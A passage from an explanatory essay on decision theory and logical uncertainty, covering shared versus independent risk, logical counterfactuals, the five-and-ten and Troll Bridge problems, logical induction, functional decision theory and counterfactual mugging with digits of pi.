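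The commenter then asked why a door between two branches should be more likely than a door from a logically impossible world to a possible one. Nobody can build either today, but with far better technology, people might open both by simulating whatever is on the other side. A very large universe could contain simulations of worlds where, say, alignment is easy, although it is actually impossibly hard. Even if humanity died out in every possible world, people from those simulations could escape and carry on.

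Dai objected that some impossible worlds seem impossible to simulate. If AI safety does require solving metaphilosophy, for example, it is unclear what a simulation of a world where it doesn't would contain. Other impossible worlds, such as one where a digit of pi is different, seem feasible to simulate, but only some of the reasons for simulating possible worlds would apply to them. He therefore thought "logical doors" were much less certain to exist than "quantum doors".

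The commenter replied that an AI will have to think about impossible worlds anyway in order to plan. For example, it might ask what would happen if it researched a theory that turned out to be useless for its goal, before knowing whether the theory is useless. This shows that AIs would have some use for impossible worlds, but an AI can consider such a question without simulating any people. Even if it did simulate people, it would still have to let them out, a problem that quantum doors have too. So the argument from doors favours physical risks only to the extent that survivors in other branches are more likely to restore what was lost than people from simulated impossible worlds are.

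### Why shared losses might feel worse

Natural selection may explain why shared losses feel worse, whether or not they are. In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, Robson (1996) uses a biological model and finds that selection favours individuals who are strictly less averse to independent risks than to risks correlated across the whole population.

Suppose, for example, that each member of a species leaves either 1 or 4 offspring, with equal probability, and then dies. If the outcomes are independent, a large population multiplies by the arithmetic mean, (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, in each generation. If everyone has the same luck, the population multiplies by 1 in a bad generation and by 4 in a good one, so over many generations it grows at the geometric mean, √(1 × 4) = 2. After 20 generations, the population with independent luck will typically be about 87 times as large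 as the one with shared luck. If a bad generation left no offspring, the geometric mean would be zero and the population with shared luck would eventually die out.

Heller and Nehama's general rule is that long-run growth is highest when individuals maximise linear utility for independent risks and logarithmic utility for shared ones. Logarithmic utility can favour splitting a group, much as a quantum lottery splits branches between strategies. *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’* considers a group whose members can travel by car, where accidents are independent, or by a plane whose crash would kill everyone on board. If the plane is ten times as safe, selection favours sending 90% of the group by plane and 10% by car. Those who drive face ten times the risk, but a plane crash would not kill the whole group.

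However, selection favours growth in a typical history, not on average over all histories. In the example above, the expected population after 20 generations is the same whether luck is shared or independent. With shared luck, most of that expected population comes from rare histories with unusually many good generations. A person who wants to maximise the expected number of lives has no reason to copy what selection favours.

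Robson notes that selection may even lead an individual to choose a gamble that is *first-order stochastically dominated*, meaning that another gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of success and a better chance of reaching some. For example, an equal chance of 1 or 5 offspring is better for a parent than an equal chance of 1 or 4. But if all parents share the same luck in the first gamble and have independent luck in the second, a population taking the first grows by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.24 per generation and one taking the second by a factor of 2.5, so selection favours the dominated gamble.

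Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, report that the contrast disappears in a model where births and deaths happen continuously, at rates that do not depend on age. It generally returns when the rates depend on age, although independent risk is not always better. They also describe laboratory experiments in which people distinguished shared from independent risks even though only the subjects in the room shared the outcome.

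None of this research concerns branches. If people evolved a dislike of shared risk, it was because lineages competed within a single world, where a group that lost everyone left no descendants. People would then have this dislike whether or not losing every branch at once is worse, so the dislike is weak evidence that it is worse.

### Fair risks and large disasters

The wish to avoid a total loss can also conflict with fairness. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) considers a planner who judges a policy only by the number of people it might kill. He shows that if she wants to balance risks equitably between individuals, she must be risk-prone, preferring a gamble to a certain loss with the same expected number of deaths. Her preference for equity therefore conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes.

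Suppose two people face independent risks of death, *p*₁ and *p*₂, that add up to a fixed total. The chance that both die is *p*₁*p*₂, which is largest when the risks are equal, so making the risks fairer also makes a double death more likely. If *u*(*n*) is the utility of *n* deaths, making the risks fairer raises expected utility only if *u*(0) + *u*(2) > 2*u*(1). A planner whose utilities meet this condition prefers an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death.

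Keeney writes about public safety, but we can substitute branches for people. Someone who wants equal risks for every branch, and judges outcomes only by how many branches are lost, should then prefer the logical risk in Dai's gamble, which is the opposite of Dai's conclusion.

The way to resolve this is to deny that only the number of losses matters. A planner who considers only that number treats the certain death of a named person the same as the certain death of someone picked by lottery, even though the lottery gives everyone an equal chance. Option B is like the lottery because everyone bears the same risk beforehand and the size of the loss is fixed. Someone who values both fair chances and avoiding catastrophe can therefore prefer B without contradiction.

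*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* offers some evidence about what people prefer. It compares the certain death of one unidentified person among *N* with independent risks of 1/*N* for everybody. When *N* is large, the independent risks give about a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more people do. The results suggest that a majority are averse to catastrophes rather than drawn to equity. This fits Dai's intuition but doesn't show that the majority is right.

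### Whether evidential reasoning removes risk aversion

Evidential decision theory offers an argument against all risk aversion in moral choices. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, compares saving one person for certain with a 1/37 chance of saving 38 people. The gamble saves about 1.03 people on average, but someone whose utility is the square root of the number of people saved values it at √38/37 ≈ 0.17, compared with 1 for the certain rescue.

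Wilkinson then points out that the universe probably contains many agents who resemble you and face similar choices. If you were an evidential agent, your choosing the gamble would be evidence that many of them will too, so you would have to compare everyone taking the gamble with everyone making the certain rescue. If 1,000 of them choose alike, the certain option saves 1,000 people and the gamble saves about 1,027 on average. The spread of outcomes is now small compared with the total, so the gamble has slightly higher expected square-root utility, 31.9 against 31.6.

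The more such agents there are, the closer the average result comes to its expected value, by the law of large numbers. If there are infinitely many, the option with the higher expected value is certain to produce the better outcome, so even a very cautious person should choose it. Wilkinson assumes that the values of separate events add up and that distant events count as much as nearby ones. The conclusion still holds if many of the other agents are only weakly correlated with you, or if a minority tend to choose the opposite. He says that someone who finds the conclusion absurd can treat it as an argument against evidential decision theory.

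Even for independent risks, the argument does not cover options with exactly equal expected value. With finitely many agents, a risk-averse person can prefer the safer of two such options, and with infinitely many, Wilkinson's rule for comparing infinite outcomes usually ranks neither above the other. So the argument could not show that Dai must be indifferent between equal risks, only that he should not accept any *extra* risk for the sake of option B.

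But the argument depends on separate outcomes averaging out. Wilkinson considers that one agent's result may be evidence about another's, because success may show that a strategy is generally good. He replies that a version of the law of large numbers still applies if the correlation falls towards zero as agents get further apart, which he finds highly plausible in practice. He does not discuss logical gambles, but they break this condition. If the trillionth digits of pi and *e* match here, they match for every agent at any distance, so adding more agents who choose option A does not bring the average closer to 90%.

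Evidential reasoning may strengthen logical risk aversion. Suppose option A carries a 10% logical risk and option B a 15% physical risk, and utility is the square root of the fraction of worlds that survive. Someone who considers only one world compares a 90% chance of survival with an 85% chance, and chooses A. An evidential agent who expects many others to choose as she does thinks B will almost certainly save about 85% of their worlds, which is worth √0.85 ≈ 0.92. A still offers a 90% chance of saving everything, worth 0.90, so she chooses B. Correlated choices reduce the expected utility she loses to the physical risk from 0.15 to about 0.08, while the loss from the logical risk stays at 0.10.

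Only part of the risk from AI would average out across branches. In the earlier invented example, a quarter of branches fail if alignment is achievable, and an evidential agent could treat that as a predictable loss. The 40% chance that alignment is unachievable in every branch would remain a gamble, no matter how many others made the same choice.

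## Reasoning about what would follow if mathematics were different

To weigh the options in Dai's gamble, you need only a probability for each possible pair of digits. An AI considering a bargain with a world where alignment is easy may already know that alignment is hard, so it also has to work out what would be the case if a mathematical fact, or something close to one, were different. Such a supposition, together with its consequences, is a *logical counterfactual*.

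Classical logic gives no useful answer when we ask what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. Suppose you look up the trillionth digit of pi, find a 3, and ask what would follow if it were a 7. You are now assuming both that the digit is 3 and that it is not. Since the digit is 3, either it is 3 or the moon is made of cheese. But you have also assumed that it is not 3, so the moon is made of cheese. The same steps prove that the moon is not made of cheese. A contradiction implies every sentence, which logicians call the principle of explosion.

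Probability theory does not solve the problem either. The probability of *B* given *A* is Pr(*A* and *B*)/Pr(*A*). Once you are certain that the digit is 3, the probability that it is 7 is zero, so conditioning on its being 7 gives 0/0, which is undefined.

Mathematicians often reason about what would follow if a proven theorem were false. *Logical Induction* gives the example of Fermat's last theorem. A mathematician might say that if it were false, some elliptic curves (a family of equations) would lack a property called modularity. This answer relies on the known link between the theorem and modularity but ignores the proof that the theorem is true. Nobody has a general rule for which links to keep and which proofs to ignore.

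### Ranking impossible worlds

The standard account of ordinary counterfactuals comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. "If I had dropped the glass, it would have broken" is true if the glass breaks in the possible worlds most like ours except that I dropped it. But if the supposition is true in no possible world, there are no worlds to check, and the account counts every conditional that starts with it as true.

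In *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, Huang and Wen (2026) illustrate the problem using Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who wrongly believed he had squared the circle. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" sounds true, while "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" sounds false. Because squaring the circle is impossible, Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories have to count both as true.

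Some philosophers, known as vacuists, accept this result. Timothy Williamson defends it because it lets logic keep more of its familiar inferences. Their opponents say that some conditionals with impossible suppositions are false. Huang and Wen report a recent proof by the logician French that every theorem of the vacuists' logic has a translation that is a theorem of their opponents' logic. If the proof is correct, rejecting vacuism weakens logic less than Williamson feared.

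The philosopher Daniel Nolan added impossible worlds to the possible ones to determine which of these conditionals are false. "If the digit were 7, then *B*" is true if *B* holds in the closest impossible worlds where the digit is 7. Nolan also proposed that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible world, so that ordinary counterfactuals keep their usual truth values. The main difficulty with the account is that this condition does not determine which of two impossible worlds is closer.

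The digit of pi discussed earlier is 3, but we can imagine different impossible worlds in which it is 7. In one, every formula for pi and every computer still gives 3. In another, the formulas also give 7, so some long sum of fractions has a different total, and an elementary step of arithmetic must come out differently somewhere. The first world changes less mathematics, but the second is the one that matters for a bet. If Omega is about to compute the digit and act on it, "if the digit were 7" should mean that Omega finds a 7.

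Lewis relied on an intuitive notion of similarity, which *A Logic of Stability* (2025) tries to make precise. One measure it considers puts worlds further apart if their histories diverged earlier. That works for a coin toss, because the closest world where the coin landed the other way is the same as ours until the toss. It doesn't help with the digits of pi, because there is no moment at which a world with different digits would have diverged from ours.

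Huang and Wen make part of the problem easier by dividing impossible worlds into those that break logic itself and those that break only metaphysical laws, such as the law that gold has atomic number 79. We can reason about the second kind with ordinary logic and conclude, for example, that gold with atomic number 50 would still be a metal. But someone still has to supply the function that selects which worlds are relevant to a given supposition, because their system takes it as an input.

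Supposing that alignment is easy leaves at least as much unspecified. Whatever makes alignment hard might also affect how brains learn, in which case a world where alignment is easy could contain very different people or no people at all.

### The five-and-ten problem

Decision theory needs logical counterfactuals even for decisions that aren't about mathematics. If an agent is a deterministic program, its output on a given input is a mathematical fact. When the program considers an act it will not choose, it supposes something false about its own code, much like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5.

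Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how this can go wrong. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and knows that it will receive whichever bill it takes. It chooses as follows:

1. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
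2. If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the 5.
3. Otherwise, it takes the 10.

This looks safe, but if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5. Let *P* be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The argument runs like this:

1. Suppose *P* has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
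3. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half is true too. In classical logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false.
4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent's own logic can prove this by going through steps 1 to 3.
5. By a result called Löb's theorem, any standard system that proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" also proves *P*. So *P* does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the 5.

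The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved that taking the money pays nothing, and the proof works only because the agent turns the money down. Nothing in the proof is false, but Demski and Garrabrant call it a spurious proof and point out that further thought won't correct the error.

Looking for short proofs first helps in this simple case, since "if I take the 10, I get 10" is easy to prove. But if a more complicated program computes the same payoffs, the spurious proof can again be the shortest.

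Another suggestion is that a real agent can never be quite certain what it will do. This avoids dividing by zero, but the resulting expectations may still be absurd. Suppose a robot almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would then expect turning right to go badly, because with damaged circuits it would perform badly whichever way it turned. If it turns left for this reason, it does so without having learned anything about what lies to the right.

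People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might make the strange prediction that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that people make decisions here in a way that nobody yet understands. A forum post, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, suggests that the mistake is to infer a choice's payoff from the fact that one made it.

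### Troll Bridge

One repair for spurious proofs is the *chicken rule*. If the agent proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. As long as its logic is sound, it can then never prove that it will leave the $10, so it can't conclude from that that the $10 is worthless.

The forum post *Troll Bridge* presents a puzzle in which this kind of repair fails, and credits the results to the researcher Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it crosses safely, or wade through the stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses and the axioms it reasons from are inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10. The axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, which almost every mathematician believes to be consistent, so the bridge is almost certainly safe.

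The agent takes whichever act has the highest payoff it can prove. It can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I have a proof that crossing pays −10, and I cross anyway.
2. I would cross only if I had also proved that crossing pays 0 or 10. My axioms then give two different payoffs for the same act, so they are inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
4. So if "crossing pays −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.
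5. Staying off the bridge pays 0, so I stay off.

The decision is defensible. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that requires a proof of safety will never get one. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded seems wrong, because it reasons as if stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

In another version, the agent weighs probabilities and follows a chicken rule that tells it to cross if it is certain that it won't. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. A similar proof convinces the agent that crossing is bad, no matter how unlikely it thinks an inconsistency is. If the payoff is 10 for crossing safely and −10 for an explosion, the agent refuses to cross, though it should cross as long as it thinks the chance of an explosion is below 50%. It also refuses if the payoff for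 an explosion is only −0.000001, though it should then cross even if that chance were 99.9999%.

A reader replied that the reasoning looks sane if worded differently: if I cross, I must have proved that I am consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so I had better not cross. The post's author agreed that the reasoning is not obviously pathological, but compared it to chess. A player has to work out where a move leads before calling it insane. If she starts by assuming that only a mad player would make it, she'll expect the mad player's later moves to be terrible too, and may reject a good move for that reason alone.

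The chicken rule protects agents that choose by proof from spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but it also makes the agents refuse to cross the bridge. *Troll Bridge* suggests that a full account of logical counterfactuals may resolve this, but allows that the puzzle may be too hard.

### Prices for unproved mathematics

Logical induction uses an imaginary stock market to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves more and more theorems.

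Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit this market, meaning make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 5 cents for later and later digits. A trader could exploit it by buying every such share, collecting 10 cents on average for each 5 cents spent. If there is no quick way to predict the digits, the price must settle near 10 cents. Traders can also correct prices without understanding the sentences. If a sentence and its double negation have different prices, a trader can profit from the gap.

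*Logical Induction* proves that a computer program can meet this requirement. For any trader, there are prices that leave it no profitable trade. The program combines more and more traders into one and sets such prices for the combined trader each day. The program is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees apply only in the long run.

These prices cannot supply counterfactuals about mathematical facts that have already been deduced. While a digit is unknown, the market can price other claims on the condition that the digit is a 7. Once deduction shows that the digit is 3, the price of "it is a 7" falls towards zero and the conditional price loses its meaning.

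Conditional prices can also be misleading before then. Suppose a reliable friend looks up the digit and tells you it is 3. You still think there is a tiny chance that it is a 7, and conditional on that, your friend probably made a mistake. But if the digit *had been* a 7, your friend would have told you so, so the conditional probability gives the wrong answer to the counterfactual question. *Logical Induction* lists giving sensible answers to questions about impossibilities as one mark of a good reasoner, but describes its own success on that point as "interesting but unclear".

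*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a post by Scott Garrabrant, describes a further problem for an agent that uses the market to make decisions. Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem, one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that taking the 10 would pay less than taking the 5. The agent believes the resulting price and takes the 5, which cancels every bet about taking the 10. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round, so the agent may go on taking the 5 forever.

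A trader this rich and perverse is a worst case, and one commenter noted that a market that gives full probability to whatever is already proved would handle this example. But the difficulty is more general, because bets about actions nobody takes never pay out, so the market can't learn from them.

The agent could occasionally take each act at random to see what happens. This works for the two bills, but it would be disastrous for an agent with an act available that could destroy the world. It also fails when others can predict the agent. Suppose the agent gets a modest reward for taking the 10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor cannot foresee the random choices, so its prediction is the same whichever bill the agent tries. The agent learns that taking the 10 always gives a higher reward, and so takes it almost every time. The predictor comes to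 expect this, and the agent loses the larger reward.

### Changing the output of one's own algorithm

Functional decision theory (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) addresses this failure by using logical counterfactuals to make choices. An agent following the theory asks, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" It imagines its algorithm giving a different output, changes everything that depends on that output, and keeps the rest of the imagined world fixed.

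They compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one displays 7336, so will the other. When the agent in Newcomb's problem imagines taking both boxes, it also imagines that the predictor expected this and left the closed box empty, so it takes only the closed box. This reasoning doesn't apply to coincidences. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

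The usual complaint is that nobody has defined what it means to change an algorithm's output. If the algorithm outputs "one box", there is no possible world in which it outputs "two boxes" on the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They also consider an agent that imagines using a different algorithm instead, but this raises the same problem, because the agent would have to imagine the predictor responding as if its actual algorithm had behaved like the new one.

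Causal decision theory can avoid the problem by treating an act as something that can be set from outside without changing its causes. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) explains why this does not work for every quantity. The average height of a class is defined by its pupils' heights, so it can't change while every pupil's height stays the same. A program's output seems to be fixed by its code and input in the same way.

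Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. An agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor would have responded to a different output. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because an agent that can prove what it will do cannot use ordinary probabilities the way a mathematician who is unsure about a conjecture can.

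Even the narrow questions can be hard. An exact copy of the agent clearly depends on the same output, but it is unclear how much should change if the predictor uses a rough psychological profile, or if a stranger tends to reason similarly. Demski and Garrabrant think that an agent's "logical control" over another should fall off sharply as the two become less alike, but they have no rule for how it should fall off.

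### Demski's proposal

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, took a different approach in his 2021 post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. He argues that what an agent expects would happen if it took an action should equal what it expects given that it does take the action, because otherwise the agent is open to a Dutch book. His argument supports evidential decision theory, but an agent that follows this theory refuses to cross the troll's bridge.

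His solution is to make the two expectations agree without calculating one from the other. Suppose an agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and its conditional expectations happen to be the same. If it found a proof that crossing yields −10, its conditional expectation for crossing would drop, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10, and it could still cross. It would be crossing because it expected to do well, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore no longer make crossing bad, and Löb's theorem would not apply. There is then no such proof to find, so the agent's two expectations never differ in practice.

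In this example, the expectations agree only because Demski assumes that they do. He looks for rules that would make them agree, and shows that very permissive rules are not enough. For example, in one version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds $1 and the closed box holds either $10 or nothing. An agent that believes its choice does not affect the prediction takes only the closed box once, as an experiment, and gets $10. It may conclude that taking both would have paid $11. It can hold that belief forever, because it never sees what the other choice would have paid.

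Demski therefore wants further rules that push counterfactual expectations towards conditional ones as the agent learns, without forcing them to match after every proof. He suggests adding constraints directly or creating a new kind of conditional bet whose price need not respond to proofs about acts. He had considered the problem "mostly settled" for about a year, but said he had not yet built a working version. His proposal also does not cover counterfactual mugging, where the agent must decide whether to pay for the sake of an outcome that it knows did not happen.

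### Recent work

No account has won general acceptance. Huang and Wen (2026) still treat the dispute between vacuists and their opponents as unresolved. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a theory of learning agents that are part of their own environment, mentions functional decision theory only as one of several candidates. It instead uses a form of evidential decision theory and requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every act and every history some positive probability, which rules out dividing by zero. But the robot that expects to turn right only after a cosmic ray strike also gives turning right a positive probability, and its expectations about what would follow are still absurd.

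## Whether to honour a bargain about a fact one could have computed

Demski's proposal leaves out the puzzle of counterfactual mugging. In this puzzle, Omega asks you for $100 if a fair coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses you $100.

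Nesov's original post, *Counterfactual Mugging*, rules out the easy reasons to pay. You hear about the game only after the toss, so you cannot sign a contract beforehand that forces you to pay. You will never meet Omega again, so you gain nothing from a reputation for paying. The coin also lands tails in nearly every branch, like the coin under a cup described earlier, so your $100 does not make many other versions of you rich. If Omega came back regularly with a fresh coin, someone who always paid would soon be ahead. Most people would then agree to pay, according to an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky reported in LessWrong's entry on the puzzle. With a single toss, almost the only gain from paying is in a case that did not happen.

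### Swapping the coin for a digit of pi

In Nesov's 2009 variant, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Omega computes the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on an even digit. Someone who has never computed the digit can assign probability 1/2 to both even and odd, so a policy of paying is again worth $4,950.

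But you can now compute the digit and prove that it could not have been odd, whereas no calculation proves that a fair coin could not have landed heads. A faster reasoner would have known the digit from the start, so it would have expected a policy of paying to lose $100.

Let *q* be the probability you gave to an odd digit when you chose your policy. A policy of paying was worth $10,000*q* − $100(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive if *q* is above 1/101, or about 1%. If *q* was 5%, for example, the policy was worth $405. If you had done enough arithmetic to bring *q* down to 0.5%, it would have lost you $49.50. So we can't solve the puzzle without knowing how much logic you knew when you chose your policy.

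Omega's task is also harder. Suppose the digit is odd. Omega then has to work out what you would have done if it had been even. If you pay only on odd digits and Omega simply runs your program, the program computes an odd digit and pays. Omega would then reward you, although you would refuse whenever it actually asked you to pay. Nesov therefore has Omega edit the program, replacing the step that computes the digit with the answer "even". The edited program doesn't pay, so you get no reward.

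One reader asked what Omega would do if the fact were that 0 is even. So much of arithmetic depends on 0 being even that there is no single step to replace. The reader concluded that Omega's answer would be more or less arbitrary and would depend on how its program worked. This is again the problem of defining logical counterfactuals. The problem disappears if Omega needs to know only what you would do if someone *told* you that the digit was even, because it can run your program with that message as the input.

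### Why an agent might pay even for a digit

The strongest reason to pay in both versions comes from *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a forum post from 2012. Imagine an AI that cannot compute the millionth digit of pi and must write a program that can. The program will then face Omega's offer on the AI's behalf, and all that matters is whether it pays if asked. Writing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that thinks the two equally likely will take the bet, so it will write a program that pays when asked, even though the program will then know that the digit is even as plainly as it knows that 2 + 2 = 4.

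An AI that expects to refuse in the program's position therefore has a reason to rewrite itself now. To avoid having such a reason, it would have to fix its probabilities for mathematical claims at the outset and act on them forever. The post calls this set of probabilities a "logical prior" and describes the conclusion as startling, because the AI would keep making sacrifices for worlds it had proved impossible.

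A reader of Nesov's 2009 post found a reason to pay that doesn't involve caring about impossible worlds. An agent that computes "even" cannot tell whether the digit really is even or the agent is an edited copy that Omega is running because the digit is odd. If the agent is the copy, paying wins $10,000 for the original. The agent can therefore accept that the digit has only one possible value and still pay, because it does not know which value that is.

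Another argument uses a symmetric version of the puzzle. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whether the digit is odd or even, and then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid in the other case. Someone who always pays is certain to gain $9,900. Someone who refuses to pay for the sake of a case that didn't happen gains nothing, and so is poorer in the actual world. The refuser can reply that once she knows the digit, paying $100 gets her nothing, because the $10,000 depends on what she would have done in the other case. The example gives her a reason to want to be someone who pays, but that may not be a reason to pay.

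In the comments on Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent learns as much as any other, but responds to each new fact in the way its past self would have wanted. It therefore never has to avoid information, except in the unusual case where someone punishes it specifically for knowing something. Soto accepts this but thinks the difficulty is that the past self must decide, before it knows much, which later discoveries should affect its actions.

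### How much logic to assume

That difficulty is mild for coins but severe for mathematics, as Scott Garrabrant explains in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). In the standard models, an agent knows all of logic from the start and lacks only observations, so it can write down in advance what to do after every possible observation, and its later selves can follow the list without thinking. An agent that is still learning logic becomes smarter over time. Its early self can't list a response to every theorem it might prove, so it has to choose a program that will later reason better than it does and reach conclusions it can't foresee. Garrabrant compares this to a person trying to direct an AI more powerful than they are.

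If the agent chooses its policy too early, it reasons badly. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives an example involving updateless decision theory (UDT). Suppose an agent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it will live among lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on everything they have learned. It actually lives on Earth, but even after it has overwhelming evidence of this, it will refuse to pay Omega, because a policy of paying would have lost it the lizards' reward. A very ignorant agent takes many such worlds seriously, and if it never revises its starting probabilities, it may keep making sacrifices for them.

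A commenter on Nesov's original post proposed No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If you expect to meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000*p*, so refusing is better if *p* is above about 33%. Others replied that once you have met Omega, No-mega remains a remote possibility. This reply works only if your prior already made Omega much more likely than No-mega.

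If the agent chooses its policy too late, it has no reason to pay. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposed running a logical inductor, the imaginary market in mathematical claims described earlier, for a limited time, then using its prices to choose a policy. The agent pays Omega if the market cannot compute the digit in that time. If the market ran long enough to determine that the digit is even, *q* would fall below 1/101 and the agent would refuse. Demski calls the method a "dirty hack", though one that solves more problems than any other he knew of.

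It is also hard to construct a starting point that excludes the right information. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tries a version of the market that is given no theorems. Its probabilities favour simple patterns, and a sequence that matches pi throughout is simpler than one that matches pi for a long time and then changes. Once the market has been given enough early digits, it can still predict the later ones, which removes the reason to pay.

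*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt at a logical prior that allows inconsistent theories. Each theory's score is the chance that it passes a randomly chosen consistency test, so a theory in which the digit is odd could still score fairly high. But the scores do not determine what the agent would do if the digit were odd, which Omega has to know.

Real negotiators could face the same choice. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), Wei Dai considers parties who build an AI together but want different things from it. They could agree now on how much weight to give each party's goals, but those weights will probably look wrong once they know the relevant mathematics. They could let the AI set the weights later, when it knows more. Or they could bargain as if they knew less than they do, so that no party benefits from what it has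 already worked out. Dai does not say which option they should choose.

In a 2024 post, Demski considers how long an agent should keep deciding from its initial point of view. Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week instead. An updateless agent whose utility is linear in money pays forever, since if the first payment was worth making, so is every later one. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 and received nothing. Demski suspects that many people who would pay at first will come to feel foolish, and more so if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

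Demski suggests that an agent should act on the probabilities it held at some earlier stage, but that this stage should gradually move forward, so that the agent eventually takes every fact into account. Such an agent could pay Omega for a while and then stop. If Omega used a fresh coin each week, the agent could keep paying, because each toss would be new. But Demski gives no rule for how fast the stage should move. An agent that moves it forward immediately never pays, and one that moves it very slowly may spend a long time serving the lizards.

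Demski also considers treating the two outcomes as parties to a bargain. The tails case might agree to give up $100 so that the heads case gets $10,000, without agreeing to do so every week forever. But the tails case gets nothing in return, so he has to assume the payment is part of a larger bargain.

The obvious objection to Demski's compromise is that an agent that expects to stop paying has a reason to rewrite itself to keep paying. Demski replies that nobody has proved that even a fully updateless agent would leave itself unchanged, and that an agent with a very ignorant starting point would probably rewrite itself for bad reasons. The later *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results on when agents keep their properties over time, covering several versions of updateless decision theory. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited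 in May 2026, still describes the compromise as something its supporters are seeking.

### Paying for coins but not for calculations

An agent could avoid choosing a logical starting point by being updateless about what it observes but not about what it calculates. A commenter on the 2012 post about logical priors gives a principled reason to treat the two differently. When you see a coin land tails, you learn which of the possible worlds you are in, and the worlds where it landed heads are as possible as before. Computing a digit instead shows you that some of the worlds you had been considering were never possible. The commenter tentatively concludes that you should not pay when Omega uses a digit instead of a coin.

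A reader of Soto's post prefers this division for practical reasons. An agent that follows it never has an incentive to avoid thinking clearly. The agent does badly if many beings like Omega make offers about mathematics, but the reader doubts that such offers are common and thinks the agent could make a specific commitment if one seemed likely.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that a strong reasoner might not even lose the $10,000. It can compute the digit itself and adopt a policy of paying only if the digit it is shown disagrees with its own result. A disagreement means it is inside Omega's imagined case, where paying costs nothing real. If the digits agree, it keeps its $100. This works only if Omega's editing misses some of the ways the agent can compute the digit, so an agent that does the calculation in an obscure part of its program may collect the $10,000, while one that does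 it openly may not. The post therefore considers the puzzle unfair, since Omega's reward depends on how an agent thinks rather than what it does.

The post's advice is to use every fact that the predictor, Omega, keeps the same in its imagined case. Suppose paying costs $1, the prize is $2, and a clue is equally likely to point either way and is right 75% of the time. Paying whatever the clue shows is worth 50 cents on average. Paying only if the clue is favourable is worth 62.5 cents, because it avoids the bet when the clue makes it a bad one. But if the clue in Omega's imagined case differs from the real one, the agent may do better to choose its policy before looking at the clue.

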